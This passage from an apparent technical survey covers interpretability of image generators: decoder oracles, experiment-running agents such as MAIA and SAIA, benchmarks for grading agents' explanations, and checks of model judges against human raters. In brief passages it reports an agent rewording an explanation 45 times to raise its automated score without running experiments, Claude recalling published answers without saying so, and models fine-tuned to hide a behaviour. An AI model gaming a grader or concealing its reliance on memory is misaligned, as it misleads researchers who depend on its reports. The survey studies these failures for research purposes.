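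A swap can succeed even if the components aren't specific to the attribute. The MLPs in early blocks, especially block 0, scored highly for every attribute, and replacing their output might carry over much of the other picture. To test specificity, the researchers trained steering LoRAs on only eight components at a time. LoRAs on the top eight components for the intended attribute succeeded in 34.4% of images, compared with 16.9% for the top eight for a different attribute and 8.1% for eight random components. This suggests that the components are partly specific on average, though for turning doors blue the difference was small, at 33.0% compared with 24.5% for the other attribute's components.

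The scores also showed that attention heads took less from text tokens at later steps. Mazur and colleagues' graphs, which were built with transcoders instead of a decoder, showed a similar shift from text to image in the same model.

### A decoder compared with feature labels

With DAO, a researcher can ask about lighting, pose or weather without first training a dictionary, finding a suitable feature and checking its label. The answer can also combine details that a dictionary would spread over many features. Because DAO attaches a language model to the generator, it might also allow researchers to use Ferrando and colleagues' method of labelling by steering in image generators. They would strengthen one feature during generation, then ask DAO what changed. Yamamoto and colleagues did not try this, and Karvonen and colleagues had mixed results when they trained language-model oracles to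 interpret SAE features.

Unlike DAO, a dictionary provides a list of features, which can reveal properties that nobody thought to ask about, such as the FLUX text feature that works against cats. DAO's component scores identify an attention head or an MLP but don't describe what that component represents, and its answers don't show which activations produced them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) offers a compromise for language models. An encoder first extracts a set of concepts from the activations, and the decoder must answer from those concepts, so a researcher can inspect them as well as the answer.

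The compute needed for training is another obstacle. The three DAOs, which cover three steps of one generator, took about 26 GPU-days to train. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a language model of similar size to DAO's Llama in 10 hours on an H100, a faster GPU. Because training takes so much compute, Yamamoto and colleagues used one model, at one size and with one random seed, so it's unknown how well the results carry over. The reading result has some independent support. In *Learning to Read the Contextual Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Dahary and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on the text side of diffusion transformers, using pictures of single people, and also found substantial information about the final image at early steps.

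No people checked the judgements in the DAO study. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the training answers, wrote the reference answers for the reading test and graded DAO against them. Gemini agreed with its grades on DAO's answers more than 90% of the time, so the grades were probably not biased towards familiar wording. But both graders compared DAO's answers with the reference answers without seeing the pictures, so if DAO had learned GPT-5.6 Luna's mistakes, both would mark them correct.

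## Agents that plan and run the experiments

An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans experiments on a model, runs them with tools, and revises its explanation based on the results. With a decoder like DAO, someone still has to think of the questions and follow up a surprising answer. Labelling pipelines don't do this work either. When Shabalin and colleagues labelled features in FLUX.1[schnell], their pipeline stopped once Gemini had rated a label, even if the rating was low.

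### The loop

An agent is built around a language or vision-language model that has a list of functions it can call. Given a task such as "describe what activates feature 2417", the model proposes a hypothesis, chooses a tool, and requests an experiment. It then reads the result, revises the hypothesis, and either requests another experiment or stops.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a typical agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that studies components of language models. In each iteration, the agent analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests the next experiments with a reason for each. The run ends when the agent gives a final hypothesis without requesting more experiments. Ordinary code runs the experiments, so the agent doesn't have to guess the measurements, though it can still misinterpret them.

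Writing down several hypotheses helps the agent choose informative experiments. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a result $r$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid r)}{P(H_2 \mid r)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(r \mid H_1)}{P(r \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose one hypothesis is that a feature represents "red" and another is that it represents "stop sign". Both predict activity on a red stop sign, so testing the feature on one barely changes the odds between them. A red apple is a better test. If the chance of activity on the apple is 90% under "red" and 5% under "stop sign", an inactive feature multiplies the odds of "red" relative to "stop sign" by 0.10/0.95, a roughly ninefold reduction. The agents described here don't calculate such odds, but their experiments are also more useful when the hypotheses predict different results.

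### MAIA and its tools

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, the template for most later agents that study vision. An earlier agent from some of the same researchers could explore only through text. MAIA uses GPT-4V, which accepts images as input, and writes short Python programs that combine the following tools.

| Tool | What it does |
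|---|---|
| Exemplar images | Finds the 15 images in the ImageNet validation set that most activate a unit |
| Text-to-image generation | Draws new test images from prompts that MAIA writes, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Image editing | Changes an existing image according to an instruction, using InstructPix2Pix |
| Unit activations | Returns the unit's activation on any image and a mask of the most active regions |
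| Description and summary | Asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V what the highlighted regions show or have in common |
| Log | Stores results that MAIA selects, for use in later experiments |

MAIA used Stable Diffusion only to generate images. It then measured how units in other networks responded to them, namely the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image encoders DINO and CLIP. MAIA did not examine any activations inside Stable Diffusion, so its results don't directly show how well an agent can explain an image generator.

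MAIA often starts with the exemplars, then generates or edits images to test a guess. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child wearing one to find out whether the wearer matters. It can also add antelope horns to a picture of a horse and measure the change in activation. On average, MAIA's labels predicted activity less well when it had only exemplars or only generated images than when it had both. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger generator, improved the labels.

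MAIA's experiments also helped to repair a classifier. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four dog breeds in pictures where each breed usually had its own type of background. When they tested it with the backgrounds swapped, accuracy was 73.1%. Retraining the final layer on the 50 neurons that a standard statistical method ranked as most informative raised accuracy to 77.9%. MAIA experimented on each of those 50 and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background, which raised accuracy to 83.7%. Selecting neurons by their labels for stored images gave 78.6% when MILAN wrote the labels and 69.0% when GPT-4V did. MAIA also ran on GPT-4V, so its advantage probably came from the experiments.

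### An agent that tests its own conclusion

MAIA stops when it judges its answer good enough. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a test that the answer must pass before the agent stops. Its agent, SAIA, looks for attributes that a classifier or object detector relies on, such as flowers when recognising a vase. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools similar to MAIA's.

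Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of Claude writes two sets of image prompts. Both sets include the object, but only one includes the attribute. FLUX.1[dev] draws the images, and the model under study scores them. If the average scores of the two sets don't differ by more than a threshold, SAIA receives the images and scores and begins another round of experiments. It can run ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

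In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in "educational settings". The highest-scoring test images showed a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA narrowed its explanation. In tests on widely used models, SAIA found that a CLIP encoder relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that the detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

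The self-test has two weaknesses. First, Claude writes both the conclusion and the test prompts, so if it overlooks a possibility, the test may miss it too. Second, if no conclusion passes within ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that scored best. The best of ten scores tends to overstate how good the conclusion is, so that conclusion needs testing on new images before anyone relies on it.

### Using MAIA on a short list of features

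MAIA takes much more computation per feature than a single labelling pass. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) proposed selecting the important features first and naming only those. The method builds image and text classifiers that base their decisions on a limited set of features. For images, it starts with an SAE of 8,192 features and adds one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains the remaining differences between the new classifier and an existing one. It selected an average of 34 features for a simple ten-class task and 447 for classifying skin lesions.

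OpenMAIA, an open-source version of MAIA, generates the names using the much smaller model Qwen3-VL-8B. As in SAIA, FLUX supplies the test images and is not the model under study. The agent has up to 25 rounds before it is prompted to conclude. It is instructed to treat an object name such as "dog" as a starting hypothesis, then work out whether the feature depends on shape, texture, colour, one part of the object or the background, for instance by recolouring a picture and measuring the activation again.

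These instructions would suit image generators too, but they did not prevent errors. The agent named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the feature's top images more plausibly showed the handle of a chainsaw. Two parts of the set-up may have contributed. The agent's main prompt contained a written summary of the top four images instead of the images themselves, to save memory, so a mistake in the summary would carry over. The instructions also allowed the agent to answer immediately if the evidence seemed decisive. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features, but they have not yet verified them systematically.

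### Competing hypotheses and a search for features

MAIA and AnyBottle's naming agent start with a chosen feature, but InterpAgent can also search for one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested InterpAgent on language models, mostly on SAE features from the Gemma 2 family, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Its supervising agent passes requests to two other agents, FeatureFinder and FeatureExplainer.

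FeatureFinder starts from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". It runs prompts from several groups through the model and records every feature's activation on each. It then uses a statistical test to compare each feature's activations on the target group with those on the other groups, corrects for the large number of tests, and drops features with small differences. A language model then screens the remaining candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4.0% of them.

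FeatureExplainer maintains several hypotheses about a feature at once. For each one, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, then measures the activations. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including detection F1 and the size of the difference between the two sets, and averages the ranks. It then writes revised versions of the leading hypotheses based on where they did worst. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or earlier if the best hypothesis stays the same and no new counterexamples appear.

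One feature was initially labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but all the revised labels described informal French phrasing, which the first label left out. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research still fit about equally well, so the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning. This is more useful than a vague label that covers both.

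The overall results are less convincing. A revised hypothesis ranked above the initial label for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could produce up to four revisions per feature, and if all five hypotheses were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A fairer test would compare the initial label with only the final revision, on texts the agent had not used while revising.

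### Turning an agent on an image generator

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study in which an agent uses analysis and intervention tools to investigate the internals of a diffusion or autoregressive image generator, so this section has no results on how many features such an agent could explain, which edits it would make or what it would cost. Such work may exist elsewhere, for instance inside companies.

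The closest example is a study of FLUX.1[schnell] in which people planned and ran the experiments themselves. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 attribution graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each, or roughly 7,500 to 15,000 in total. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the later intervention worked. An agent should follow the same rule, because reporting only successful interventions would make its explanations look better than they are.

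Automation without an agent has gone somewhat further. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) trained SAEs at different noise levels of an image generator and recorded which features were among the most active on each of 10,000 samples. A standard causal-discovery algorithm then inferred which features might influence others across noise levels, producing a diagram of possible causes from coarse concepts to fine ones. The algorithm runs once and doesn't design experiments to test doubtful connections, which an agent could do.

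Much of the software that such an agent would need already exists. DreamReader, which Prakash and colleagues released in March 2026, organises experiments on image generators into four workflows:

- **Localisation** scales, zeroes or corrupts parts of the network at chosen denoising steps and ranks them by their effect on the image.
- **Steering** learns a direction for a property and applies it at different places and strengths.
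- **Stitching** trains a small network to translate activations from one model or module into those of another.
- **The SAE workflow** trains a dictionary, produces a card of top activations for each feature, and ablates or scales features.

In DreamReader, a user sets up each experiment in a configuration file, launches one run or a series, and receives a summary in a standard format. An agent could write the file and read the summary. DreamReader also records the model version, the random seeds and the full details of each intervention, so a person could repeat any experiment behind an agent's conclusion. However, an agent that read only the standard scores would have rejected the most successful of the Jack Sparrow edits, so it would have to look at the images too.

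The agent would also need different tools from MAIA's. MAIA changes the input image and measures a unit's response, whereas an agent studying a generator would need to intervene on features during generation. It would also need the prompt, starting noise and denoising step for every exemplar, because the same feature may be active for different reasons at different steps.

### An invented run: from "red" to "stop sign"

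The run below shows how such an agent might work. The feature, calls and numbers are all invented. Feature 2417 is on the image side of FLUX.1[schnell], and a one-pass pipeline has labelled it "red" using images masked to show only the middle of each active region. Before starting, the agent chooses which denoising step to measure and decides to count the feature as active if its activation exceeds a tenth of its normal maximum.

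| Call | Result | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the 15 most activating images without masks | All contain something red: a stop sign in 12, another red sign in 3 | Keep "red"; add "red signs", "red octagons" and "stop signs" |
| 2. Generate a red apple, a red car and a red door, with ten starts each | Active in 1 of 30 | Drop "red" |
| 3. Generate a red shop sign, a red no-entry sign and a red octagonal tile, with ten starts each | Active in 2, 3 and 4 of 10, always weakly | Prefer "stop signs" |
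| 4. Generate "a white stop sign on the road" with 20 starts, and have a separate VLM report each sign's colour | 13 signs are red and 7 are white; strongly active in all 20 | The sign need not be red |
| 5. Take ten of the red signs, remove the word in one copy and make the sign round in another, then encode each copy, add noise and measure the feature with an empty prompt | Active in 10 of 10 unedited pictures, 9 without the word and 8 with a round sign | Neither the word nor the outline is essential by itself |
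| 6. Ablate the feature on "a stop sign at a crossroads" and on "a red apple", with 20 starts each; on the first prompt, also ablate an unrelated feature of similar strength | The sign disappears or changes type in 12 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for the unrelated feature; all 20 apples stay red | The feature helps to draw stop signs |
| 7. Have a separate model write 12 prompts for stop signs and 12 for similar things, and generate one image from each | Active in 11 of 12 and 1 of 12 | Log "stop signs of any colour" and stop |

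Call 2 best separates the four hypotheses, because only "red" predicts activity on the apple, car and door. An agent that began by generating red stop signs would have found the feature active every time and learned almost nothing.

In call 4, the agent has to look at the pictures instead of assuming they match its prompt. Mazur and colleagues found that FLUX often draws a red sign when the prompt asks for a white one. If feature 2417 had represented "red", it would have been active on the 13 red signs, and an agent that assumed all 20 signs were white would have wrongly counted those 13 as evidence against the "red" label.

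The empty prompt in call 5 addresses a problem specific to image generators. In the earlier calls, every picture of a stop sign came from a prompt that contained the words "stop sign", so the feature could have been responding to the text rather than the picture. Since it also responds to the pictures without the text, the label describes something in the image.

Call 6 tests the feature's effect on the picture instead of what activates it. The stop sign still appeared in 8 of 20 images, so other features probably contribute. The log should keep that number next to the label, because a user who wants to remove stop signs needs to know that this feature alone is not enough.

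Mazur and colleagues' real "red" feature has the opposite relationship to stop signs. Text features for "stop sign" increase its activity, so stop signs could easily appear among its top images, and an agent might wrongly rename it "stop sign". Testing the feature on the same red apples, cars and doors would help prevent that mistake, because a true "red" feature should be active on them.

### How runs go wrong

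Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs a person to keep it from confirming its first guess and drawing conclusions from too few images. The two faults reinforce each other. If a label is right for only 70% of images, three tests in a row will all agree with it 34% of the time ($0.7^3$), but ten in a row will do so only 3% of the time. An agent that is biased toward its first label and stops after three successes will therefore accept many mediocre labels.

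MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe results, which helps because that copy isn't given the agent's preferred hypothesis. But MAIA chooses when to use this tool, and the researchers observed that it did so mainly after earlier hypotheses had failed or when images were complex. A confident but wrong hypothesis about simple images might therefore never be checked this way. It would be safer to require an independent description of every result that could decide between hypotheses, and at least one experiment that could disprove the leading hypothesis.

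Some errors come from faulty images. MAIA's editing tool sometimes left in an object it was supposed to remove, removed the wrong one, or changed too much of the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was unreliable on prompts such as "a flagpole without a flag". The researchers therefore told MAIA to phrase edits positively, for example by asking to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt instead of asking to remove it, but some failures remained.

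When the subject is an image generator, the agent can't solve this by switching to a better one, because it has to study the pictures that FLUX actually makes, including the wrong ones. An outside editor can still supply controlled test images, as in call 5, but someone has to check the edits. A model that mislabels a chainsaw handle as a fuel nozzle could just as easily approve a bad edit. AnyBottle's agent also reports its confidence from 0 to 100, but that figure comes from the same model and may reflect the same mistake.

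Running out of time is less of a problem than stopping early, since extra rounds seem to bring diminishing returns. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that most improvements appeared in the first one or two revisions. A hard limit is still necessary because each round requires model calls and new images. The invented run generated 204 images for one feature, while a one-pass labeller can reuse stored images.

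At an assumed ten minutes per feature, an agent would need about 30 years of continuous work to cover the 1.57 million features that Mazur and colleagues extracted from FLUX.1[schnell], but under six hours to cover 34 selected features. It is therefore sensible to label every feature first with a method that uses little compute, then use an agent for the features that matter for a planned edit or audit and those whose labels fail on similar negative images.

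## Grading an agent's explanation

An agent can confidently label a real feature, but there is no known correct label to compare it with. Researchers have tried four substitutes: artificial units whose meaning they set themselves, predictions about new inputs, explanations that experts have published, and features that experts chose for a given concept. The scores come from image classifiers, image encoders and language models, so they are only indirect evidence about agents working on FLUX or Stable Diffusion.

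### Artificial units with a known meaning

To test MAIA on vision, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons. Each is a program with a hidden phrase, such as "stripes". When MAIA submits an image, the object detector Grounded DINO searches it for what the phrase describes, and the detector's confidence serves as the neuron's activation. A segmentation model outlines the matching area. Some neurons detect one concept, some detect either of two ("trains or instruments"), and others detect a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

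Crowd workers compared two descriptions at a time against the hidden phrase and picked the better match. For "tail", one pair was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

| Comparison | How often workers preferred the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA and MILAN | 73% |
| Human experts and MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA and human experts | 53% |

The experts used MAIA's own tools on a quarter of the neurons, or about 21. With so few, 53% is best treated as a tie, although the paper reports a margin of error of only 0.1 percentage points. The lead over MILAN is more convincing because the hidden phrases came from the same collection of human descriptions that MILAN was trained on, which should have favored MILAN. However, a forced choice sets no minimum standard for accuracy, so a description can win just by being less wrong than the other.

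Synthetic neurons are probably easier to explain than real ones. The researchers used only concepts that the detector could find, so the concepts are simple. Each synthetic neuron can also be described correctly in a few words, whereas feature 9984 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 may respond to a diagonal arrangement of almost anything. The highlighted area always contains what activated the synthetic neuron, which isn't always true in the late layers of real encoders. And because synthetic neurons don't feed into anything, they can't be used to test labels that describe a feature's effects.

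*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) graded agents on real networks whose parts have known functions. The networks were 84 small transformers that process symbols instead of images. Other researchers had compiled them from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, then retrained them so that the weights resembled those of ordinarily trained networks but each part kept its function.

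The best agent assigned the right one of five roles to 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. Written descriptions of the components scored lower, at most 0.59 out of 1. The best agent named the overall task correctly for 83% of the networks, but it also had examples of inputs and outputs, so it could have worked out many tasks without understanding any component. Agents built on the stronger models usually started from reasonable hypotheses and went wrong when testing them. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of the agent's attempts to run code succeeded.

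### Predicting what activates a unit

If an explanation is right, it should predict how a unit responds to new images. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested this on 100 real units from each of three vision networks. For each label from MAIA, MILAN or a human expert, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for images that should not. A separate copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven best-fitting and seven worst-fitting prompts for each label from the pooled set. DALL-E 3 generated the images, and the researchers compared the average activations.

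Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, and one method labels it "trains". If another method's label mentions dogs, the pool will contain dog prompts. The "trains" label will wrongly predict that the unit stays inactive on them. But if every method misses the dogs, the test probably will too. MAIA's labels predicted activity better than MILAN's on all three networks, and often as well as the experts' labels did.

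Average scores can also hide runs that produce no label. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, about 10 of 100 units in one classifier and 20 of 100 in another had no label after the first attempt. Including repeats, the runs cost about $65 for the first classifier and $116 for the second. A fair evaluation should count failed attempts in the score or report how many repeats the agent had.

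A scorer's mistakes can affect an explanation's score as much as the explanation itself does. In a LessWrong post on automating interpretability, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 SAE features in the language model Gemma 2 2B. On automated scores, their agent's explanations averaged 81.6%, those from a fixed labelling pipeline 83.8%, and those from human experts with access to steering 67.6%. For one feature, the pipeline's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

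Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble applying careful explanations with several conditions. That is plausible, but their view that the human explanations were better rests partly on quality criteria they chose themselves. The scores also affected the agent's behaviour. In one run, the agent rephrased an explanation 45 times to try to improve its score by 2%, without running another experiment. It rarely used steering, because describing a feature's effects didn't raise its score.

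### Reproducing published explanations

Another option is to give an agent a problem that people have already solved. In March 2026, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested this on six published analyses of language models. Each analysis had identified the components involved in a task and grouped them by function. In one task, indirect object identification, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper's Claude-based agent explained each component, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to a published one.

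The agent's results were competitive with the human analyses but rarely matched them perfectly. The agent designed its own experiments, averaging about 14 tool calls per component, but on this test it did no better overall than the same model interpreting a fixed set of experimental results in one pass.

The published answers were not always reliable. One study had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so it would have been unfair to mark the agent wrong for disagreeing with the published label.

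Claude could also recall at least one answer. When asked about the indirect-object study without being given any experimental results, it listed specific attention heads and their functions. This recall was hard to detect from Claude's work as the agent, because it didn't mention that it recognised the task, seldom used the original terms, and still made mistakes. For another task, Claude could guess an explanation close to the published one. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recall.

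To test whether the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version. Scores fell substantially only when the shuffled version made up more than 70% of the mixture. The fall suggests that Claude was using the evidence. Lower amounts of noise had little effect, which could mean either that Claude was relying partly on memory or that it could still find the pattern.

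The paper proposes a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and those that determine what it passes on (OV), then calculated

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

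where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. A silhouette score then measures whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. If a head's average distances are 0.2 and 0.3, for example, its score is $(0.3-0.2)/0.3 = 0.33$. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | One pass, average |
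|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones on every task, but usually worse than the experts'. The test evaluates only the grouping, so a coherent group of heads would score well even if the agent's description of it were wrong. A version for FLUX could swap attention heads and measure the change in the picture, but it wouldn't evaluate the description either.

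### Finding the feature an expert chose

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse task, finding the feature that matches a given concept. It has 20 tasks on the language model Gemma 2 9B, with concepts such as Portuguese, cats and tax filing. In each task, the agent searches a dictionary of 131,072 SAE features by writing texts and measuring which features they activate. It then submits one feature, which the researchers compare with a reference feature that experts selected.

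Three scores measure different qualities. $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$ are the average positions of the agent's and expert's features when all features are ranked by activation on texts about the concept. AUROC is the chance that a text about the concept activates the agent's feature more than a control text does. $T_f$ is GPT-4o's average rating, from 0 to 4, of how relevant the model's output is when the researchers steer with the feature.

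$$\text{Rank} = 100 \cdot \frac{2r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f+r_{\text{exp}}} \qquad \text{Activation} = 100\max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$$

$$\text{Steering} = 100\max\left(0,\ \frac{T_f-\max(T_{\text{base}},T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

$T_{\text{base}}$ is the same rating measured without steering, and $T_{\text{random}}$ is the rating measured when steering with a random direction of equal length. The table shows four of the ten agents tested.

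| Feature chosen by | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents were good at finding features that distinguish texts about a concept from other texts, but much worse at finding ones that steer the model. Part of the reason may be that they could measure activations but had no steering tool, so they couldn't test a feature's effect before choosing it. Some of the expert features came from public presets for steering. The gap therefore doesn't show how well the same agents would do with a steering tool.

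Agents also misread their own measurements. On one run of the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that was less active on its Portuguese text (3.81) than on the English translation (4.50). On the cat task, it read its measurements correctly and rejected a candidate that was more active on "Copycat killer" than on sentences about cats.

Using one expert feature as the reference can penalise a good alternative. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.8 on steering, compared with 85.0 for the expert's. But its average position was about 49 times further down the list than the expert's, so its Rank score was only 3.97, which lowered its overall score to 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the expert's. Someone who wanted to make the model write Portuguese might reasonably prefer Sol's feature.

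### Whether internal tools help an agent

An agent can also use an explanation to predict what a change to the input will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a language model's activations improves such predictions. They first used an AI agent to find unexpected behaviour in responses to a large collection of prompts, mostly from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

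A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. Some versions of the agent could make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in free text), or an SAE with labelled features.

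None of the tools improved predictions about Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools sometimes gave the agent useful information and sometimes misled it. Their output usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included this causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

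This is good evidence against assuming that more internal information improves an agent's predictions, but it covers only one kind of task, predicting how prompt edits affect text responses. The agents couldn't steer features or patch activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The study doesn't test whether an agent could use internal tools to repair an image generator. Mazur and colleagues made a repair of this kind when they used attribution graphs to correct the colour of stop signs.

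The same kinds of tools have helped in tests where researchers fine-tuned a language model to hide a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because the hidden behaviour stands out. For instance, if a model has a secret word, a tool may detect that word in the activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

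### A known-answer test for image generators

An equivalent test for an image generator would train a chosen property into a chosen feature. Suppose the property is blue pottery, $d$ is a direction in one block's activations, and $y$ is 1 at patches showing blue pottery and 0 elsewhere. Fine-tuning could minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,(d^{\top}h-y)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ is the generator's usual loss and $h$ is a patch's activation. This would make $d$ respond to blue pottery, but the generator might still draw the pottery by another route. Training would therefore also need to copy the value along $d$ from one generation to another and reward the model when the pottery appears or disappears accordingly. The networks in Khan and colleagues' benchmark came from a similar procedure. Before testing an agent, the researchers would have to confirm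 that ablating $d$ removes the pottery.

The planted features should include some that are difficult to explain, and the test should have a control with no planted meaning.

| Feature | What activates it | Effect on the picture | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Blue pottery | Adds blue pottery | A label that is too broad, such as "pottery" |
| Conditional | A dog with a leash | Adds a leash to a dog | Leaving out the condition |
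| Different cause and effect | A harbour | Adds fog | Using one label for both |
| Random direction | No single property | No consistent property | Inventing a meaning |

The agent would receive only the features' numbers and its usual tools. It would have to describe what activates each feature and what the feature does, then predict the results of prompts and edits it had not tried. Because the researchers would plant new properties for each test, the agent couldn't recall the answers from a published paper.

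Cywiński and Deja used a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with known styles and objects, though nobody had assigned these to particular features. Kravets and colleagues mapped image information onto labelled features in a vision-language model. Combining the two ideas would give a generator in which both the properties and the features that represent them are known.

A planted property might still be unusually easy to find, as hidden behaviours are in fine-tuned language models. Mixing ordinary images into the fine-tuning data and choosing properties the generator already draws could make it harder to find. An agent would probably still score higher on planted properties than on features the generator learned on its own.

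## Comparing model judges with human raters

In a test with planted features, someone would still have to decide whether each picture showed blue pottery. Many studies of image generators leave such decisions to a model judge, which is a language or vision-language model used in place of a person. Yamamoto and colleagues used model judges throughout their work on the diffusion oracle without having people check the judgments. To find out how far to trust a model judge, researchers have to give people the same pictures and questions and compare the answers.

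### Designing a human check

Mazur and colleagues compared model judges with human raters on ten of their intervention experiments on FLUX.1[schnell]. Each item was a pair of images from the same prompt and random start, one unedited and one edited. The annotator saw the prompt, the pair and one multiple-choice question that the researchers had written in advance. The researchers did not reveal which intervention had produced the edited image, and they shuffled the pairs within each experiment.

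Hiding the condition keeps annotators from favouring the edit the researchers hope will work. Fixing the answers in advance stops anyone from deciding later that a cat-shaped smudge counts as "cat removed". Shuffling matters because people often become stricter or more careless as they go, which would bias the result if they rated one condition first and another last.

The annotators could still tell that an edit had taken place, so they might have looked harder for changes. The control edit in the reflection experiment provided a good check on this, because it produced 85 pairs in which nothing should change. The annotator marked all of them as unchanged.

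Practice also helps human raters, especially when the question is unusual. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) showed people the ImageNet photographs that most activated each of two features from different domains, and asked whether the features matched. Participants first completed ten practice trials with handmade features. Some of the real trials were controls that used features from SAEs not trained to match.

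Having several annotators label the same items shows whether the question has a clear answer. Five of Mazur and colleagues' ten experiments, covering 1,524 of the 4,099 items, had three annotators each. The group used the majority label, or the first annotator's label for the 53 items on which all three disagreed. The other five experiments had one annotator each, so they don't show how much another person's answers would have differed.

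### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k\, q_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of items to which the first and second raters give label $k$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

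In the experiment that suppressed "cat" features at early or late denoising steps, a vision-language model agreed with the annotators' majority label on 94% of items, with a kappa of 0.88. These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.50:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.88$$

In the experiment on baseball bats, agreement was only 49% and kappa was 0.34, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.23:

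$$\kappa = \frac{0.49 - 0.23}{1 - 0.23} \approx 0.34$$

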